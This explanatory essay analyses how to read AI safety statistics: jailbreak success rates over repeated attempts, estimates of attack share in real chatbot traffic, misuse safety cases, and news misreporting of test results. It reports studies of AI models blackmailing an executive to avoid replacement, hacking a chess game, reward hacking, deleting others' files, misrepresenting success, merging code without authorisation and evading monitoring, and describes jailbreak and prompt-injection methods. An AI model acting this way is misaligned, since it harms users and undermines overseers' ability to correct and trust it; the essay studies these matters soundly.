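| Tries per request | ASR, requests vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) | ASR, every request at 9.1% |
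|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

The first column grows more slowly because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are hard. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues had already explained this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, N. But if enough requests have success probabilities near zero, the average of that chance across requests shrinks only as a power of N. Every prompt on the list worked on Llama 3 8B within the allowed number of tries, so it lacked these hard requests, and its ASR rose faster than a power law.

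In the earlier example, if the 2 percent were an average over requests that vary with α = 0.4 and β = 19.6, the ASR within 200 tries would be 62 percent instead of 98 percent. The failure rate would still be 2.1 per million if attackers made equally many attempts at each request. So the manager can't recover s from an ASR over many tries unless he also knows how the requests vary.

Feng and colleagues tested their method with three attacks, two models and two judges, on 159 requests from HarmBench. They made 10,000 attempts per request to learn the true values, then tried to predict the ASR at 1,000 tries from only 100 of the attempts. Their best version starts from the ASR measured at n tries and uses the fitted α only to extend it:

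1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The baseline, which inserts each request's observed success rate into the formula for N tries, was off by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors in its main results average 1.66.) The baseline does badly because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. A request with a 1 in 500 chance of success per try will usually show no success in 100 tries, yet it has an 86 percent chance of at least one in 1,000.

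The spread can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random changes to a request's characters with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR on the first try, but the random changes overtook it by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, the random changes reached 93 percent and ADV-LLM 75 percent, according to one of the two judges. The fitted parameters suggest that further tries add little for ADV-LLM, because its α and β are both below one, which describes a list where many requests succeed almost always or almost never.

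The Beta distribution passed statistical checks for only 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. *Depth, Not Breadth* also tried a variant that allows some requests to be unbreakable, using a different fitting method. The variant gave an ASR of 55.3 percent at 100 tries, compared with a measured 67.0 percent, so the paper did not use it for larger N. A single Beta curve couldn't describe both the group of requests that succeeded on nearly every try and the long tail that rarely succeeded.

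Even a perfect forecast of ASR@1,000 would describe only what a persistent attacker can do with this list of requests. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues move closer to real traffic by assuming that each incoming prompt is harmful with probability a. For repeated attempts at one harmful request, they replace N in the scaling law with the expected number of harmful prompts, N · a. They assume that harmless prompts never cause a failure, so f is zero, and they don't estimate a.

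In the Beta model, a one-shot ASR can also be a misleading estimate of s. Suppose attackers pick requests from the distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and try each one until it works or they have made 1,000 attempts. They average about 172 attempts per request and succeed on 89 percent of the requests, so about 0.5 percent of all attempts succeed. The one-shot ASR is 9 percent, about 17 times higher, because attackers stop after a few attempts on easy requests but make hundreds on hard ones. Attackers who reuse a working prompt raise s.

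### How many requests are attacks

The share a is the hardest number in the formula to find, and the public evidence is old or indirect. The most direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They counted uses of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts and checked whether either of two toxicity classifiers flagged the response.

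The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times. If each use is one turn of a conversation, they account for 0.37 percent of the 2.64 million turns. Their success rates ranged from 16 to 71 percent, averaging 52 percent when weighted by use. For these prompts alone, a · s is then about 1,900 successes per million turns, almost a thousand times the 2.1 per million in the invented example.

These numbers don't apply to a current commercial service. The models are obsolete, and users needed no account, which probably attracted people who wanted to stay anonymous. "Success" means that a classifier flagged the response as toxic, and most of the toxic messages users sent were sexual. The count also covers only seven prompts and leaves out every other attack, so the real share was higher.

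The same data show that attacks with well-known prompts can be a small part of the problem. The classifiers flagged 6.58 percent of the chatbot's turns, and the seven jailbreaks account for about 3 percent of the flagged turns. The rest must come from other attacks, later turns in conversations that began with a jailbreak, and users who simply asked.

In this collection, "Do Anything Now" had the most users, 531, and the lowest success rate, while "JailMommy" had the fewest users, 45, and the highest success rate. Seven prompts are too few to establish a pattern, and "Do Anything Now" may have become popular while it still worked better. But the manager can't assume that the most successful attacks will spread the furthest, which would make a and s rise together, or that attackers will all use the strongest attack a tester can find.

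*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from WildChat and five other public collections. It classes 73,941 of them as failed jailbreaks and 36,288 as successful ones. Taken at face value, these counts give *a* = 5 percent and *s* = 33 percent.

But the classification depends on toxicity scores, not on what the user intended. A conversation counted as a failed jailbreak if only the user's messages were toxic, and as a successful one if the model's were toxic too. An insult can count as an attack, while a polite request for nerve-agent instructions may count as normal. Conversations in which only the model was toxic also counted as normal, so this data can't provide f. Two of the collections come from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, where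 attacks are much more common than in ordinary use.

Creo and colleagues' comparisons within the data are more useful than the totals. In WildChat, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, but the toxicity of the model's responses dropped in June 2023. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to an OpenAI update that month. So s seems to have fallen while a hardly changed. Creo and colleagues also found that messages in jailbreak conversations were barely more complex than those in normal ones, on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Few of these users can have been sending long strings of optimised gibberish, so the success rate of a suffix search would be a poor estimate of their s. Creo and colleagues warn that this could change if researchers publish stronger attacks that ordinary users can copy.

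More recently, Cunningham and colleagues reported that their final filter flagged 0.05 percent of Anthropic's production traffic, or one request in 2,000. This is not a reliable estimate of the attack share, because some flagged requests are harmless, the filter misses some attacks, and it covers only one class of weapons. To estimate a from such a filter, people would have to read a random sample of the flagged requests and a much larger one of the unflagged requests to find the attacks it missed.

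### From attack effort to expected misuse

A count of failing responses isn't enough to estimate the worst harms, because someone planning a biological attack needs many answers over weeks or months, and most people who get one forbidden answer do no damage with it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could estimate harm from red-team results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level.

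The calculation starts with a red team that tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how much time each member spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they get answered. This gives a curve E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Let Q be the number of requests per day that a person could use if there were no safeguards. The model assumes that the safeguards delay him but change nothing else:

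p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here p_with(t) and p_without(t) are the probabilities that someone who spends t days on the attempt succeeds, with and without safeguards. The expected harm is then

harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average probability of success

The developer averages over how long people are willing to keep trying. It then repeats the calculation for a world without the AI system and subtracts the result to find the harm the system adds.

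In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20 people a year make an attempt. Anyone who gets 60 answers has a 10 percent chance of success, and anyone who gets fewer has none. At one request per day, getting 60 answers takes 60 days without safeguards. Half would spend that long, so the expected number of successes is 20 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 1 per year. If the red team's results imply that getting around the safeguards adds 40 days, an attempt takes 100 days. If only one person in ten would spend 100 days, the expected number falls to 0.2. If three in ten would, it is 0.6, even though the red team's results are the same.

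Most of the inputs are therefore not things a red team can measure:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time to evade the safeguards | Measured by a red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured by a second red team, with expert adjustments for illegal methods |
| Usable requests per day, and chance of success with an unprotected model | Expert estimates based on tests of the model's capabilities |
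| Chance of success without AI | Expert estimate |
| Attempts per year, time people will invest, damage per success | Expert estimates |

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, so they don't report real values for any of these. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. The calculation is structured like the formula for F, with the number of attempts per year in place of a. Doubling that number doubles the estimated harm, whatever the red team finds.

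The model also makes six simplifying assumptions, including that attempts are independent of each other, that they occur at a steady rate, and that safeguards matter only by how much they slow attackers down. Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that they overstate the risk. The independence assumption may be hard to make conservative, because one published jailbreak can help many attackers at once.

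The safety case also depends on the claim that the model's behaviour in the evaluation represents its behaviour in deployment. Clymer and colleagues support this claim by arguing that models don't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That was a judgment about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to defend it again for each new model. If a model does behave differently after release, the red team's hours could overstate the protection by any amount.

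Clymer and colleagues account for published attacks by simulating the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the estimated risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because people who start an attempt after the jailbreak appears still need time to finish. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, before the risk reaches that limit. The red team keeps working after release and watches forums and black markets for new jailbreaks so that the developer learns of them in time. The argument depends on the harm taking weeks of work and many requests. A month is too long when a few answers are enough to do serious damage, and Clymer and colleagues do not resolve that case.

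## Test rates reported as if they were deployment rates

News stories often report test results, usually as a single percentage, but rarely report the failure rates that the manager needs. To interpret a test percentage, a reader has to know what it is a percentage of and how the testers chose the inputs.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, is a well-known example. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of overseeing a fictional company's email, with the goal of serving American interests. Each model learned from the emails that a new executive, Kyle, was having an affair and was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of test runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

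Each percentage is a share of 100 responses to the same prompt, so it estimates r(x) for that prompt. For Claude Opus 4, r(x) probably lies between 90 and 99 percent. The experiment did not measure p(x), so it can't show how much such blackmail would add to F.

The researchers had also searched for this prompt, repeatedly rewriting the scenario to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. They closed off harmless alternatives by implying that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the CEO and the rest of the board, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. This was an adversarial search, even though no one in the story asks the model to do harm. It also makes the comparison between companies uneven. GPT-4o blackmailed Kyle only 15 percent of the time, but a search aimed at GPT-4o, which Anthropic says it did not do, might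 have found a scenario with a much higher rate.

Other versions of the scenario gave very different blackmail rates. With the threat of replacement but no conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4's rate was 86 percent, and GPT-4.1's was about zero. When the researchers kept both pressures but told the model not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 96 to 37 percent. With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone.

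In one variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. In 21.4 percent of 500 responses, it stated that the situation was real, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of those. When it stated that it was in a test, it blackmailed him 6.5 percent of the time. The model might behave worse in a real situation than in a test, although Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

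Anthropic was mostly careful in describing the rates. It labelled them "simulated" and wrote that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. It also said "we don't expect these scenarios to be common for today's models". But the first chart shows only five models, all with rates of 79 percent or more, while the full chart includes four with rates of 15 percent or less.

Anthropic also calls the current probability of such harm in real use "very low". That may well be true, but the experiment can't establish it. A hundred control responses without blackmail put an upper bound of about 3 percent on a model's blackmail rate for that one control prompt, and provide no bound for other prompts.

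### How others reported the blackmail rates

Nolan's (2025) Fortune headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, includes the condition "when their goals or existence is threatened". This is better than leaving it out, but it suggests that any such threat would produce similar rates. GPT-4.1's drop from 80 percent to about zero shows that the details matter. The headline also doesn't mention the search for a prompt that worked or the lack of alternatives.

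Peter Salib, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, wrote that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage and even murder to avoid replacement or shutdown. This is a claim about what models can be made to do, not how often they do it, and he says clearly that the evidence comes from simulations. The claim is nearly right for blackmail. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail anyone with the original prompt, but did so 12 percent of the time after a small addition. The murder claim rests on a scenario that Anthropic calls extremely contrived, with results for only ten models, one of which had a rate of about zero. All 16 models leaked documents at least sometimes in one espionage test, but that test involved no threat to replace them.

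The PYMNTS headline *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* is more accurate. The word "can" limits the claim to what is possible, and "if cornered" describes the scenario well.

The blackmail story had already attracted attention a month earlier. According to Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, as quoted by Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4 would "often" attempt blackmail "in these scenarios". The statement is accurate, but without "in these scenarios" it would read as a claim about ordinary use. Anthropic stated the limit more directly when it and OpenAI later tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat, it described its tests as covering simulated settings "rather than ordinary use cases".

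Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have raised a broader objection to research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge AI researchers to avoid these mistakes.

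Anthropic's experiment is more than an anecdote because the researchers counted responses and ran controls, but a hundred responses to one prompt still cover only one scenario. Anthropic's statement that models "calculated" harmful behaviour as the best option is more open to the charge of attributing human traits to them, because it relies on written reasoning that Anthropic says may be unfaithful.

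Palisade Research's chess experiment also left models without an honest way to succeed. Ward (2026) opens *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* by reporting that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of runs when told to beat a chess engine that it couldn't beat fairly. If he had left out that o3 couldn't win fairly, a reader might have thought that it cheats in 88 percent of all chess games.

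### At least one success in 15 attacks

Readers can easily mistake a success rate over several attempts for the rate per attempt. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

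The middle column of this table shows the results for 15 different attacks, as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The last column shows what each attack's chance of success would be if all 15 were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attacks | Equivalent chance per attack |
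|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% |

The true averages will differ from the last column because some attacks and tasks are easier than others. But the calculation shows that at least one of 15 attacks can succeed against a model almost every time, even when most individual attacks fail.

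In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, published on the technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) misreported a Gray Swan result. He wrote that Nemotron "was attacked successfully in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean about 14 successes out of 15. Gray Swan's chart gives the chance of a successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, and InternetUA correctly reported a 94.3 percent chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed.

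Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In the contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts, each a single message, and 157,308 attempts (2.8 percent) succeeded. Only 1,179 participants (26 percent) succeeded at least once.

The two figures are consistent only if the attempts or the successes were very unevenly distributed. If every attempt had a 2.8 percent chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 99.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Either many participants gave up after a few messages, or some were much more skilled than others. The success rate per attempt also varied by model, from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron.

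A company can't take its own failure rate from any of these percentages, because that rate also depends on how much of its traffic is attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports costs in dollars, which readers are unlikely to mistake for frequencies.

### Cheating in 25 scenarios

Another Gray Swan benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is checked instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan runs each model as an agent in 25 scenarios, calculates how often it cheats in each, and averages the 25 rates. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

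GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8 percent. Faisal's article says that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios, but there were 25 scenarios, so even one is 4 percent of the total. An average of 0.8 percent could mean that the model cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8 percent.

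How well these percentages apply outside the test depends on how Gray Swan chose the scenarios. Its researchers write the tasks, which it describes as "ordinary", and keep them private so that they stay out of training data. This does not establish whether they kept scenarios because models often cheated in them, which would make the rates higher than on a random sample of similar tasks. It would be wrong to assume that they did. Even if they did not, the 25 scenarios should not be treated as a random sample of ordinary work, because a test of cheating needs tasks where cheating is possible, and many real tasks may offer no useful shortcut.

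Different scenarios can give different rates and even a different ranking. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1 percent. On a benchmark under development at Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Faisal gives Gray Swan's confidence interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2 to 7.8 percent, far below the 30 percent on the other benchmark. A buyer can't use that interval to predict how the model would do on other kinds of tasks.

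In one environment, peralice also added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post describes these results as very tentative, and peralice chose this change expecting it to be the most revealing. Even so, a model that cheats less when it recognises a test may cheat more often in deployment than in the test.

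*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are "far less likely to cheat". This comparison is reasonable because all the models faced the same scenarios and the gaps between the top and bottom models are very large. The article's short description, "The end of reward hacking?", goes much further than an average over 25 scenarios allows. Faisal is more careful and warns that a low cheating score is "no safety certificate".

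### When the researchers go too far

Researchers as well as journalists sometimes overstate test results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the baseline prompt, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Two earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis compares his result with these and calls his own the "ground truth".

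Only the second audit uses the same denominator. Kouremetis reports that models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, and 26.1 percent without cheating. The difference, 15.4 percent of all runs, is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.3 percent. It is still about 50 times higher, which is good reason to suspect that cheating was more common than people thought.

Different models with different tools may cheat at different rates, and neither the earlier rates nor the new one applies to models in general. The results also depend heavily on the setup. In Dreadnode's experiment, the study's measure of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under the strictest prompt, which warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The study's title slightly overstates even the baseline results, in which one of the 22 models did not cheat.

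Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cyber tasks. The headline is accurate but gives no rates, and it would also be accurate if each model had cheated once in a thousand runs.

Authors can prevent much of the confusion by stating the conditions under which each rate was measured. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) does this for AI agents that can see each other's work. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that runs such agents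 can't use any one of these figures as its failure rate, because its rate depends on how often its agents see a cheat and whether its tasks resemble those in the experiments.

### Sessions from real use

Tests on real traffic, such as Williams and colleagues' measurements in ChatGPT, start with inputs that users sent. A model then grades each conversation against written instructions for identifying known kinds of misbehaviour, so the measured rates would omit any kind that nobody has described.

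*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research lab Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2 percent contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2 percent severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert. Others merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved it.

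These are shares of sessions, not of messages or actions, and a long session gives an agent more chances to misbehave. With 8,600 independent sessions, chance would move a rate of 2 percent by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The choice of sessions matters more, because they came from a public dataset, SWE-chat, and from Transluce's own coding work, and may not resemble sessions at a bank or a games studio.

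The detector is another source of error. If it wrongly flagged one harmless session in a hundred, about half of the 2 percent would be false positives. It could also miss an agent that misrepresented its work without leaving a sign in the transcript. Even with these limits, Zhang's figures come much closer to a failure rate than the test scores do, because nobody designed the sessions to make the agents misbehave.

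Real incidents don't give a failure rate without a count of total uses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, collected from public posts. The site marks its data as "reports, not verified events". It labels 6.0 percent as reward hacking and 3.4 percent as severe. These are shares of the reports, not of all agent uses, and people are much more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that worked.

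### Corrected wordings

Most of these results fit in one sentence without losing the conditions that give the numbers their meaning.

| Published wording | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Nolan: "up to 96% blackmail rate" | Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 responses to one fictional scenario, which Anthropic had tuned to make Claude models misbehave and which seemed to leave no other way to avoid replacement. |
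| Faisal: "attacked successfully in 94.3% of 15 attempts" | In Gray Swan's test, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3 percent chance of falling to at least one of 15 different prompt injection attacks. |
| Faisal: GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in "0.8% of scenarios" | Averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. |
| Kouremetis: "The ground truth is an order of magnitude worse" | When 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks with Dreadnode's baseline prompt, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. |
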